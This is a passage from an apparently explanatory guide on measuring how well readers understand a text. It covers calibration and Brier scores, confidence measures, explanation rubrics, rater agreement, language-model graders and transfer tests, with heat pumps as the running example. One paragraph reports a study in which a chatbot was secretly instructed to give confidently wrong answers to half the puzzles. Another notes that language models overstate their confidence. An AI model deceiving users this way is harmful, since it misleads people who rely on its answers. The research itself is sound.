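The term (p − o)² is the penalty for stating *p* when the right figure was *o*. The rest is what the reader would have lost even after stating *o*. If ō is the share of true statements in the whole test, averaging over all the groups gives

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

where

- calibration error = the average of (p − o)²
- resolution = the average of (o − ō)²
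- uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

and each group counts in proportion to its size. The uncertainty depends only on the questions, and is 0.25 when half the statements are true. (Meteorologists call the calibration error "reliability", which is unrelated to the reliability of a test.)

Here are three readers who judged the same 20 statements, half of them true:

| Reader | Probabilities | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
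|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0.5 for all 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 |
| Emma | 0.9 for ten (8 true), 0.1 for ten (2 true) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17 |
| Felix | 0.1 for the ten true ones, 0.9 for the ten false ones | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.81 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.81 |

Calibration doesn't measure how much a reader knows. Anyone who judged readers by calibration alone would rank David, who is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing, above Emma, who is slightly overconfident but knows a lot. They would also approve of a text that taught readers only that nobody can be sure of anything about heat pumps.

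Resolution alone is no better. Felix has the highest possible resolution because his answers completely separate true statements from false ones, but he mistakes every true statement for a false one and vice versa. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives a simple test for whether probabilities are useful. Resolution should be larger than calibration error, which is the case for Emma but not for Felix.

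### Better calibration without more knowledge

People can become better calibrated without learning anything about the subject. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices looked at pictures of white blood cells and gave the probability that each was a "blast", an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 cells, seeing the right answer after each one, and then 100 more, seeing an AI system's prediction after each. Finally, they took a test without help or feedback.

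The AI was right 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which were much more cautious than that accuracy justified. Another saw corrected probabilities, most of them near 0 or 100%, and a third saw only the words "blast" or "non-blast". Calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041 in the group that saw the cautious probabilities, and hardly changed in the other two. But accuracy rose by about three percentage points in all three groups, and the groups did not clearly differ in how much their resolution improved.

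The researchers also checked whether people had learned which cells were hard to judge. They fitted a curve to each person's answers to correct any general over- or underconfidence, then measured how informative the corrected answers were. If someone had simply moved every answer towards 50%, the correction would undo the change. The corrected answers were only slightly more informative at the end than at the start, and the gain was about the same in every group. People had copied the AI's caution but had not learned which cells were hard to judge.

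The experiment shows that a fall in calibration error is poor evidence that people have learned about the subject. A tester who relied on it would have wrongly concluded that the cautious display had taught people about blood cells. The experiment took place in a single session, so it doesn't show whether the caution lasted.

### Why short tests mislead about calibration

Binned calibration error has a more basic problem, which is that chance makes it too high. Consider a perfectly calibrated reader who spreads their answers over five bins, stating 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. With only a few statements in each bin, the share that are true will differ from the stated probability by luck, and squaring the differences stops them from cancelling out. For N answers, the expected error is

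(0.09 + 0.21 + 0.25 + 0.21 + 0.09) / N = 0.85 / N

where each number in brackets is *p*(1 − *p*) for one bin. With 100 answers this is 0.0085, which is small. With 20 answers it is 0.043, so a perfectly calibrated reader would look about as badly calibrated as the best group in the blood cell experiment, whose final test used 120 answers per person. Chance inflates resolution as well. Someone who scatters 20 answers at random over five bins will appear to have a resolution of about 0.05.

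Using fewer, wider bins reduces this problem but hides real errors. Suppose a reader gives 80% to five statements that are all true, and 100% to five others, of which four are true. In a bin from 80% to 100%, the average probability is 90% and nine out of ten statements are true, so the error is zero, even though the reader was too cautious about the first five statements and too sure of the other five. The error also depends on how answers at the edge of a bin are assigned, because people often give round numbers, and an answer of 60% might fit in either of two bins. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* calculates the error both ways and averages the results. It also notes that estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 answers or more.

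A tester comparing two texts can pool the answers of many readers. If 200 people each judge ten statements, the 2,000 answers give a fairly smooth calibration curve. But the curve describes the group, and it can lie on the diagonal even when half the readers are overconfident and half are underconfident. For a short test, it is safer to report two numbers that don't require sorting answers into bins: the Brier score, and average confidence minus the share of right answers.

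### Telling one's right answers from one's wrong ones

A tester can also ask readers how sure they are of each answer and check whether they are surer of the right ones. This works with any question the tester can mark right or wrong.

Suppose a reader answers six questions. The four right answers have confidence ratings of 90, 90, 70 and 60, and the two wrong ones have ratings of 70 and 50. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives eight pairs. The right answer has the higher rating in six pairs and the lower rating in one, and the last pair is a tie. The gamma correlation works here as it does for ratings of whole texts, and ignores ties:

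gamma = (6 − 1) / (6 + 1) = 0.71

The *area under the ROC curve* counts a tie as half a success:

area = (6 + 0.5) / 8 = 0.81

This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties split evenly. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The curve comes from trying different cut-offs, as *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* explains. Each cut-off gives one point on the curve. At a cut-off of 70, for example, three of the four right answers and one of the two wrong ones count as "confident".

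Both statistics depend only on the order of the ratings. If the reader lowered every rating by 40 points, neither would change, so neither can detect overconfidence. *Building metamemorial knowledge over time* lists faults of gamma that include insensitivity to the size of differences and very low stability between two halves of the same test. Neither statistic can be calculated for a reader who gets everything right, because there are no wrong answers to compare with.

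Gamma and the ROC area also depend on how much the reader knows. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures using large sets of answers to two-choice questions, and found that both rose steeply when the questions were easier. A text that teaches people a lot will therefore tend to raise both, even if readers judge their own answers no better than their new knowledge would predict.

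Psychologists developed *meta-d′* to deal with this. Here *d′* measures how well a person tells true statements from false ones. A standard model of such decisions predicts how closely confidence should follow correctness if the person rates their confidence using all the evidence behind their answers. Meta-d′ is the value of *d′* at which the model would predict the ratings the person actually gave. The correction comes from dividing one by the other:

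M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

Suppose reading a text raises someone's d′ from 1.0 to 2.0 and their meta-d′ from 0.8 to 1.6. Their M-ratio, which is meta-d′ divided by d′, is 0.8 both times, so they know more about heat pumps but are no better at using that knowledge to rate their confidence. Meta-d′ alone would have suggested that their confidence ratings had improved greatly. Rahnev found that dividing by d′ removes most of the effect of easier questions and slightly overcorrects.

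All of these measures need many answers from each person. Rahnev calculated how well scores from odd-numbered and even-numbered questions agreed, and how well scores from different days agreed, where 1 means perfect agreement:

| Answers used | Odd and even questions, average of all 17 measures | Different days, M-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
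| 400 | 0.97 | 0.42 |

A hundred answers are enough to measure how well someone tells their right answers from their wrong ones in one session, but even 400 don't reliably predict how well they would do so on another day. Average confidence was much steadier, with agreement between days above 0.86 at every test length, so how sure people feel in general is apparently the more stable trait.

A ten-question quiz therefore can't show whether a particular reader knows which answers to trust. It can still help compare texts if a thousand people take it. The tester can count the pairs within each reader, add up the counts and calculate one gamma for each text. Because gamma rises with knowledge, the tester should also report the share of right answers.

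### Do people who know least overrate themselves most?

In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who do badly on a test greatly overestimate how well they did. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) gives the best-known figure: students in the bottom quarter placed themselves at the 62nd percentile on average, about 50 percentile points too high. The usual explanation is that people who lack the knowledge to answer correctly also lack the knowledge to see that they are wrong.

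Critics reply that much of this pattern would appear without any such burden. If nobody knew how they ranked, everyone might guess the 62nd percentile. People in the bottom quarter average about the 12th percentile, so they would overestimate by 50 points. People in the top quarter average about the 87th, so they would underestimate by 25. The graph would look like the Dunning-Kruger effect even though everyone was equally ignorant of their rank.

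Luck exaggerates the pattern further. Some people are in the bottom quarter because they had a bad day or guessed badly, so their score understates their ability and a sensible estimate looks inflated. A tester can remove this effect, called regression to the mean, by sorting people into quarters using the odd-numbered questions and comparing their estimates with their scores on the even-numbered ones.

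The pattern doesn't disappear when researchers allow for luck. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, reanalysed data from an earlier replication, in which 3,543 people had answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. Their model estimates each person's underlying skill, θ, separately from the score. The share of questions that people think they got right is then

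Φ((θ + b) / σ)

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal curve, *b* is a general tendency to overestimate, and σ shows how weakly people's estimates follow their skill. Accurate estimates would mean *b* = 0 and σ = 1. The typical values for these people were *b* = 0.23 and σ = 1.78. With those values, someone skilled enough to get 16% right would think they had got 33%, while someone who should get 84% right would think 76%.

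This answers the objection about luck but doesn't establish the double burden. The model uses the same σ for everyone in the group, so it shows that people's estimates follow their skill too weakly, but not that weaker people are worse judges of themselves. The people who know least can also overestimate their scores most and still be the least confident. This happened when Fernandes and colleagues gave the same questions to 246 people who could use ChatGPT. The lowest-scoring group averaged 10.8 out of 20 but estimated its score at 15.3, while the highest-scoring group estimated 17.7.

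*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence: thinking one is better than other people, thinking one is better than one really is, and being too certain of what one believes. Kruger and Dunning's percentiles show the first. A test of understanding needs to detect the other two, because a reader may be right that they know more about heat pumps than their neighbours and still be much too sure of what they know.

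### When confidence rises faster than accuracy

Good information should make people more accurate, and more confident where they have reason to be. A tester can check this by comparing the change in accuracy with the change in confidence.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. About two-thirds could consult ChatGPT, which had hidden instructions to answer a random half of the puzzles correctly and confidently give the tempting wrong answer to the rest. People without the chatbot got 45.8% right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the chatbot was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, or about 51% overall. Accuracy was therefore about 5 percentage points higher with access, while average confidence was nearly 12 points higher, at 77.0% compared with 65.3%.

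The size of that gap depends on the decision to make the chatbot wrong half the time. If people had used it the same way and felt equally confident, a chatbot that was right about two-thirds of the time would have raised their accuracy as much as their confidence, and a better one would have raised it more. Today's models would solve nearly all such puzzles. It is more worrying that people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident. In a later experiment, 450 people rated their confidence in each answer separately, and it was about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. But they rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, instead of 20%, when the researchers paid them for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had solved it.

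Explanations may raise people's confidence without improving their accuracy. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered on their own, then saw an AI's answer, and finally an explanation of it. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. The explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy, although the statistical evidence for the change in confidence was fairly weak (p = 0.029).

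Without a comparison group, it is easy to blame AI for overconfidence that people would have had anyway. Fernandes and colleagues' title and summary stress that people with ChatGPT scored three points higher than an earlier sample and overestimated their scores by four. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* illustrates the study with a diagram in which AI widens the gap between estimated and actual scores. But Fernandes and colleagues ran a second experiment with its own group working without AI, and promised both groups extra pay for accurate estimates:

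| | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Average estimate of own score | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| ROC area for confidence in single answers | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Scores and people's estimates of them were both higher with ChatGPT, by about the same amount, and both groups were equally poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. A less favourable reading is that the ChatGPT users made fewer errors but expected a smaller share of them. They made 6.7 errors and expected 2.9, while the others made 10.3 and expected 6.4.

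Whether people ask for AI advice or are simply shown it may also matter. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports one study in which confidence followed accuracy less closely among people who had asked for advice, and another in which simply being shown advice did not weaken that link. This suggests that deciding to rely on the AI disrupts self-judgement, but the people who asked for advice may already have been worse at judging their answers.

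Readers could also pick up overconfidence from the AI. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, the models' average stated confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. People in the blood cell experiment copied a communicator's general level of certainty, and readers may do the same with an AI.

In all of these AI studies except the blood cell experiment, people answered with the AI's help, so their confidence may have been a reasonable judgement of the AI rather than of themselves. To find out whether readers know which of their own beliefs to trust, the tester has to take the AI away and ask for new answers and confidence ratings.

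## Can the reader explain it in their own words?

A test question gives away part of its answer. If a tester asks whether the refrigerant in the outdoor coil is warmer or colder than the air, a reader who had never thought about its temperature now knows that it matters. A reader asked to explain how a heat pump works gets no such hint and has to supply every step, so the tester can see which ones are missing.

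The simplest task of this kind is *free recall*, in which readers put the text away and write down everything they remember. It shows what they can retrieve without a cue, rather than only what they can recognise in a multiple-choice question. In a *written explanation*, readers describe how or why something happens, which also shows whether they can connect the facts.

In *teach-back*, a clinician asks a patient to explain the instructions in their own words, then corrects any mistakes. A patient who would have picked the correct answer, "three times a day", from a list may say "twice" when explaining, and the clinician learns of the mistake before the patient goes home.

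In a *concept map*, the reader writes ideas in boxes and joins them with labelled arrows. Someone who draws an arrow marked "heats" from the compressor to the room, but no arrow from the outdoor air, probably thinks all the heat comes from electricity. *Information-seeking process and clinical scenario solving*, a study in nursing education, found that people's maps of trauma and diabetes cases scored higher after they searched for information. It notes that some earlier studies only counted the boxes, connections and levels. Counting is quick, but it gives a wrong arrow the same score as a right one.

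Readers can also write advice for someone else, which requires them to decide what matters. This can reveal mistakes the tester did not anticipate. For example, a reader who tells a neighbour to switch off the heat pump in frost has misunderstood something that a quiz might not have covered.

### Fluent and hollow, clumsy and correct

Suppose that Grace and Henry read the heat pump text and then explain it. Grace writes:

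> A heat pump circulates a refrigerant with a very low boiling point. The refrigerant evaporates in an outdoor coil, an electric compressor raises its pressure, it condenses in an indoor coil, and a valve lowers the pressure again. This cycle takes heat from the outdoor air and releases it indoors, delivering about three units of heat per unit of electricity.

Henry writes:

> The stuff in the pipe is colder than outside, even when it's freezing, so the air warms it up. Then it gets squashed and squashing makes it hot, hotter than the room, so the room gets the heat. Then they let the pressure off and it goes cold again so it can get more.

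One way to score them is to split the source into *idea units*, each a single small statement, and count how many each reader reproduces. The heat pump text might have 12, such as "the refrigerant has a very low boiling point" and "the valve lowers the pressure". Another way is to list the causal links that make the machine work:

1. The refrigerant outdoors is colder than the air, so heat passes into it.
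2. Squeezing the gas makes it hot.
3. The gas is then hotter than the room, so heat passes into the room.
4. Lowering the pressure makes the refrigerant cold again, so it can take in more heat.

The *rubric*, or written marking scheme, might give a point for each link if the reader states both the cause and the effect, in any words.

| | Grace | Henry |
|---|---|---|
| Idea units (out of 12) | 9 | 7 |
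| Causal links (out of 4) | 0 | 4 |

Grace gets credit for mentioning the boiling point, the evaporation and the three units of heat, all of which Henry leaves out. But Henry explains why heat would leave freezing air, and Grace doesn't. Idea units measure how much of the text a reader can reproduce, so they suit a test of memory. Causal links are better evidence that the reader has formed a situation model.

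Grace may still know more than she wrote. Perhaps she thought the temperatures were too obvious to mention. An omission is weaker evidence than an error, so the tester should ask her why heat passes from freezing air into the refrigerant before concluding that she doesn't know.

### How well do the raters agree?

Even with a rubric, raters have to make judgements, such as whether "the air warms it up" means that heat passes into the refrigerant. Two people should therefore score the explanations separately, ideally without knowing which text each reader had. Some of their agreement will be due to chance, and *kappa* removes it:

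kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters check 100 explanations for the first causal link. Each finds it in 50, and they agree on 80. They would agree on half by chance, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Now suppose the text was clearer, so each rater finds the link in 90 explanations, and they agree on 90. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The raters agreed more often, but kappa fell because each gave nearly all the explanations the same mark. *Exposía* (2026), a study of students' research proposals and peer feedback, therefore also reports agreement without the correction for chance. A tester should do the same, especially when a text works so well that most readers get full marks.

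For a total score, a disagreement of three points should count for more than a disagreement of one. *Quadratic weighted kappa* squares the gaps:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between the two raters' scores) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

If the average squared gap between the raters' scores is 0.5 when they score the same explanation, and would be 2 if their scores were paired at random, weighted kappa is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) calls values above 0.70 substantial agreement and values above 0.80 strong. For comparison, *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (2025) reports 0.745 for human raters on a large collection of school essays.

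High agreement makes the marks reliable but not necessarily valid, since two teachers may agree because they both admire Grace's prose. Someone who understands the machine but is writing in a second language may do worse than Henry, so the tester could let people speak, draw or use their first language. Long answers also have more chances to earn points, but a rubric with four links reduces this advantage, as does a word limit.

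Random assignment spreads good and bad writers evenly between texts, but it doesn't stop readers from copying phrases. "A very low boiling point", for example, comes straight from the heat pump text. A communicator that ends with a neat summary gives its readers something to repeat, and they will look better informed than readers of a plainer text. The tester can take the text away, ask for an explanation a ten-year-old could follow, and check the answers for phrases from the source.

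### Explaining also teaches

An explanation task can change the understanding it is meant to measure. *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994) describes an earlier study in which eight college students worked through physics examples. The four who later solved the most problems (82% correct, compared with 46% for the other four) had given themselves 15.3 explanations per example, while the others had given 2.8. But that could just mean better students explain more.

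Chi and colleagues asked 14 eighth-graders to explain each sentence of a 101-sentence passage on the circulatory system as they read it. Another 10 students read the passage twice, so that both groups spent roughly equal time on it. The students who explained improved more from pre-test to post-test, which included literal and inference questions. Those who gave the most explanations all formed a correct mental model of the circulation, while many of the other students did not.

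A likely reason is that textbooks leave a lot out. The one in this study stated the function of only 11 of the 22 parts it covered, and didn't explain why the vein from the lungs has no valve. Students who tried to explain each sentence had to fill such gaps themselves. The study was small, though, and the students who explained most may also have been the most able. *Eliciting explanations*, a 2016 review, found a growing number of studies in which prompting people to explain improved some aspects of their learning but reduced others.

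Teach-back is meant to teach. Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information*, studied 483 patients leaving a Dutch emergency department. The first 239 had an ordinary conversation with the doctor. For the next 244, a nurse then asked them to restate their diagnosis, treatment, follow-up appointments and reasons to come back, and went over anything they had missed. A researcher questioned both groups about the same four subjects, scoring each answer from 1 to 4:

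| | Ordinary discharge | With teach-back |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete understanding of at least one subject, at discharge | 49.0% | 11.9% |
| The same, by telephone 2–4 days later | 53.1% | 34.1% |

Teach-back took an average of 1 minute 39 seconds. The difference between the groups shrank from 37 percentage points to 19 within days, which suggests that part of the initial benefit came from having just rehearsed the answers. The researchers did not assign patients at random, and the design can't separate the effect of explaining from that of the nurse's corrections. *Teach-back*, a systematic review, reports that 95% of studies found the method effective, but most measured learning immediately afterwards, so long-term evidence is scarce.

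To use teach-back as a measure, the clinician should record the patient's first explanation before correcting it. The measure also depends on clinicians using teach-back, which they may do less often than they think. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a study in which medical residents believed they used teach-back 60% of the time but used it only 2.5% of the time.

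The order of tasks also affects the results. If readers explain a heat pump before they take a quiz on it, the explaining may raise their quiz scores and will probably lower their self-ratings. If they take the quiz first, they will learn from its questions which steps to include in their explanation. With enough readers, the tester can avoid both problems by randomly giving half of them the quiz and half the explanation task.

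### Does thin advice mean thin understanding?

In *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun report seven experiments with 10,462 people. Participants learned about a topic through a language model or a web search, then wrote advice on it. Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, describes three of the comparisons:

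- 1,104 people learned how to plant a vegetable garden from either Google or ChatGPT.
- 1,979 people typed a single query on the same topic and all got the same results, presented either as linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary.
- Other participants read about healthier living through either ordinary Google results or Google's AI Overview.

People who had read AI summaries spent less time learning and less time writing their advice. They said they had learned less and felt less ownership of what they wrote. The advice was shorter, mentioned fewer concrete facts and varied less from person to person. According to infoDOCKET (2025), 1,501 evaluators who didn't know where the advice came from found it less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

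The experiments are good evidence that AI summaries lead to thinner advice, though in samples this large even a small difference can be statistically significant. It is less clear whether the people who wrote the advice also understood less. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* reports that the researchers judged depth from participants' own reports, human ratings and automated text analysis, none of which is a test with right answers.

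Less effort could have affected the advice in two ways. People who put less effort into reading probably learn and understand less, while people who put less effort into writing may leave out facts they know. Pay did not depend on the quality of the advice, so participants had little reason to write down everything they knew. Yun's summary in a New Mexico State University report, "Less effort in, sparser and less original thinking out", fits both explanations.

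The self-ratings don't settle the matter because, according to Science News Explores, participants rated their learning after writing the advice. Someone who had just written three thin sentences may have judged their learning by those. Originality is also a questionable sign of understanding. People who understand a heat pump should explain it in much the same way, whereas those who misunderstand it may each get it wrong differently.

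The experiment with identical results rules out the explanation that the language model supplied fewer facts. After participants write their advice, a researcher could ask them direct questions about those facts and pay for correct answers, to separate understanding from effort in writing. Lower scores among readers of the summaries would mean they had learned less, while equal scores would mean their advice was thin because they put little effort into writing it.

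Other studies only partly fill this gap. In *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (Divekar, Guerra and colleagues, 2025), 20 students learned about the internet and the power grid, one with ChatGPT and the other with Google. They had up to ten minutes to learn about each topic and ten to write an essay, which outside experts graded against a rubric. Neither tool led to broadly better essays. But 20 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and the students could consult their notes while writing, so the essays partly tested note-taking. By contrast, in *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more engagement but scored lower on multiple-choice and short-answer questions than a group using traditional study methods. That looks like a real loss of understanding, although the comparison was not with web search.

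An evaluator who used free-form advice to compare AI systems would therefore partly measure how hard people tried. Asking everyone to cover the same points, such as why a heat pump works in frost, would make the comparison fairer.

### Language models as graders

Testers prefer multiple-choice questions mainly because marking explanations by hand is slow. A language model can apply a rubric to thousands of explanations in minutes, but its marks may not match those of human raters.

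*Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) found almost no agreement between the models and human raters on university students' essays, with weighted kappa ranging from −0.04 to 0.02. The same model also often gave different marks when it marked the same essay again. Different models agreed moderately with each other about coherence and originality, but hardly at all about whether a proposal was feasible or relevant. Because models can agree with each other but not with people, comparing their marks can't replace checking them against human marks. The low kappa values show that the models did not tell better essays from worse ones in the way that the human raters did. They don't prove that the models' marks were far off, because kappa can also be low when most of the essays deserve similar marks.

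That evidence comes from one set of essays, marked by models that are now old. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) pools 890 results from studies in which models scored children's answers to ten short questions, and its subtitle refers to AI's "short-answer shortcomings and wording weaknesses". The fairest standard for a model is how well human markers agree with each other. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (2026) uses this standard for British school exam answers, comparing each model's average agreement with two examiners to the examiners' agreement with each other.

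A single agreement figure can hide serious errors. Suppose a teacher gives equal numbers of explanations 0, 1, 2 and 3 points out of 4, and a model always gives one point more. The correlation between their marks is a perfect 1, and weighted kappa is 0.71, which counts as substantial agreement, even though every mark the model gives is wrong. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) therefore also reports *signed bias*, the average amount by which a model marks too high or too low.

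If a grader scores every explanation too high by the same amount, the comparison between two communicators isn't affected, just as it isn't by a constant overestimate in self-ratings. But a grader that is more generous to fluent writing can favour one communicator. Suppose a grader gives polished explanations one point too many. If 60% of one chatbot's readers write polished explanations and only 20% of another's do, the first chatbot gains an average of 0.4 points over the second without its readers understanding any more.

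To check for this, people should mark a random sample of explanations from each group of readers and calculate the model's bias separately for each group. The model should also judge each causal link separately, so that people can see which ones it credits wrongly. Including some explanations like Grace's and Henry's in the sample also helps, because a grader that scores Grace's higher will give an advantage to communicators whose readers learn to sound informed.

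## Can the reader use it on a problem they have not seen?

A reader with a good memory can pass an explanation task by repeating the communicator's explanation. Repeating it doesn't work if the tester asks about something the communicator never mentioned. *Transfer* means applying what someone has learned to a problem that nobody taught them. Transfer is near if the problem resembles those in the text, and far if it doesn't.

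Here is one of each for a reader of the heat pump text:

- Near: "In summer the machine can run in reverse, so that the refrigerant boils in the indoor coil instead of the outdoor one. What happens to the room?"
- Far: "Air pressure is higher in a valley than on the mountains above it. Why does wind get warmer as it blows down a mountainside?"

The room gets cooler because the refrigerant absorbs heat from it and releases that heat outdoors. The wind gets warmer because the higher pressure compresses the air, and compressing a gas heats it, with or without a compressor. The second question includes the pressure in the valley because the text doesn't, and a reader who understands compression could still fail without that fact.

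### How far is far?

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether far transfer happens much. Bransford and Schwartz (1999), in *Rethinking Transfer*, describe a 1901 experiment in which practice at estimating the areas of rectangles hardly helped people with circles and triangles. In 1993 Douglas Detterman concluded that transfer is rare and depends on how similar the two situations are, while others reported that students could learn critical thinking skills that carried over to new subjects.

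Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blame the stalemate on researchers who used "far" for quite different things. They propose nine dimensions. Three describe what transfers: the skill itself, which may be a fixed procedure or a general principle; the change in performance, such as greater speed or a better approach; and the demands on memory, which are higher if people have to work out for themselves which piece of knowledge to use. The other six describe the context, and might look like this for heat pumps:

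| Context | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Air conditioners | Mountain winds |
| Physical | The room where they read the text | A cellar with a broken heat pump |
| Temporal | The same afternoon | Next winter |
| Functional | Another quiz | Choosing a heating system |
| Social | Alone, as before | In an argument with the family |
| Modality | Another written question | A repair |

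The question about the wind is far from the text in knowledge domain, but a reader who answers it on paper ten minutes after reading has made a near transfer in every other respect. Barnett and Ceci therefore think it is a mistake to look for a single number for how much far transfer people achieve. They find substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but other conditions have not been tested. A tester who reports "far transfer" should say which of these dimensions changed.

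### A solution that people had and did not use

A doctor wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to do it would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays would harm neither. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave this problem to 50 students, and only 8% found the intended solution, which is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions so that their effects add up there.

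Other students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all have mines that a large force would set off, so he splits his army into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same time. In one experiment, 27 students memorised this story and two irrelevant ones, wrote all three down from memory, and then tried to solve the tumour problem. The researchers told 12 of them that one of the stories might contain a hint, and 11 of the 12 solved it. Three of the 15 who weren't told this also solved it. Two of those three gave only partial solutions and said it hadn't occurred to them to use the stories, so perhaps just one student had noticed the connection.

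The students without the hint remembered the story about as well as those with it, recalling an average of 33.5 of its 43 statements compared with 32.1. The two other stories were not the only source of difficulty. When 37 students read the fortress story by itself, 43% solved the tumour problem before getting a hint, and 76% had solved it by the end. Some of them had started on the tumour problem before they read the story, but they were no more likely to see that the story was relevant. Extra time doesn't explain the improvement after the hint, because none of the ten students who read an unrelated story found the solution on a later attempt.

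The experiment used small groups and a single problem, but the effect was very large, and Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, also found that a hint made people significantly more likely to solve the problem. Someone who fails a transfer problem may therefore understand the text but not realise that it applies. Bransford and Schwartz add that many reported failures of transfer happened because people hadn't learned the original material well enough.

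A tester can tell these cases apart by asking several questions in order:

| Question | If this is the first one the reader gets right |
|---|---|
| "Why does wind get warmer as it blows down a mountainside?" | They noticed the connection and used it |
| "The heat pump text may help. Would you like to try again?" | They could use the idea but hadn't noticed that it applied |
| "What happens to the temperature of a gas when you squeeze it?" | They know the fact but couldn't apply it |
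| None of them | They never learned it, or have forgotten it |

The order matters because the last question nearly gives away the answer to the first. As with any other test, people who haven't read the text should get the same questions. The score after the hint is a fairer measure of understanding, but predicting whether readers will use what they know when nobody prompts them requires the score before the hint.

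The problem must also be equally new to all readers. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, where everyone got the hint, 76% solved the tumour problem after reading about the attack on the fortress, but only 49% did after reading a version in which the general spreads his troops over the roads to stage an impressive parade. So readers can do well on a transfer test because the example in their explanation resembles the test problem. If the explanation came from a chatbot, an evaluator should check the conversation for similar examples before counting any answer as transfer.

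### Wrong options that people believe

Most people start a physics course with firm beliefs about motion. They may think that a ball flying upwards must have an upward force acting on it. A *concept inventory* is a multiple-choice test that uses these beliefs as wrong answers. A question in this style would be: *You throw a ball straight up. Ignoring the air, which forces act on it after it leaves your hand?* (a) Gravity alone. (b) Gravity, and an upward force from your throw that gradually runs out. (c) An upward force until the ball reaches the top, then gravity. The answer is (a), but (b) feels right to many people who can do the calculations.

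The best-known example is the Force Concept Inventory, which covers Newton's mechanics in everyday language. Its wrong options came from interviews with students. Someone who guesses on its five-option questions will get about 20% right, while someone who consistently holds the mistaken common-sense beliefs may score lower, so the test can distinguish guessing from misconceptions.

Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods*, collected results from this test and an earlier version of it for 62 introductory courses with 6,542 students. He compared the courses by normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that a class achieved:

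| | Traditional courses | Interactive courses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of courses | 14 | 48 |
| Number of students | 2,084 | 4,458 |
| Average normalised gain | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Courses with a gain below 0.3 | 14 | 7 |

In traditional courses, students mostly listened to lectures, followed set instructions in the lab and took exams they could pass by applying standard procedures. In interactive courses, they worked on problems about the concepts and got immediate feedback from other students or the teacher. A class that started at 45% would typically finish at about 58% in a traditional course and 71% in an interactive one. No course reached a gain of 0.7.

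The survey also provides some evidence for normalised gain, which had almost no correlation with a class's starting score (0.02). Classes that started higher tended to have lower raw gains (a correlation of −0.49) and higher final scores (0.55). Normalised gain is therefore a reasonable way to compare classes with different starting scores, though this doesn't prove that equal gains took equal effort.

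Hake did not assign the courses at random, and he got much of the data by asking teachers to send it in. As he acknowledges, teachers whose students gained little seldom report it, so the average for interactive courses is probably too high. The Harvard experiment on lectures and group work is better evidence that the teaching itself makes a difference, because every student had both kinds of class.

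Hake says most physicists would agree that a low score shows a lack of understanding, but physicists have disagreed about whether students with high scores have a single, coherent concept of force or a collection of correct answers.

A tester building an inventory for heat pumps would first interview people who had read about them. Some will probably say that frosty air contains no heat, and others that the electricity produces all the warmth. These beliefs would become wrong options on the test. The number of readers who choose each wrong option is worth reporting along with the total score. If a text replaces the first belief with the second in half its readers, their score may not change at all, even though the text has had a considerable effect.

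### Learning the next thing

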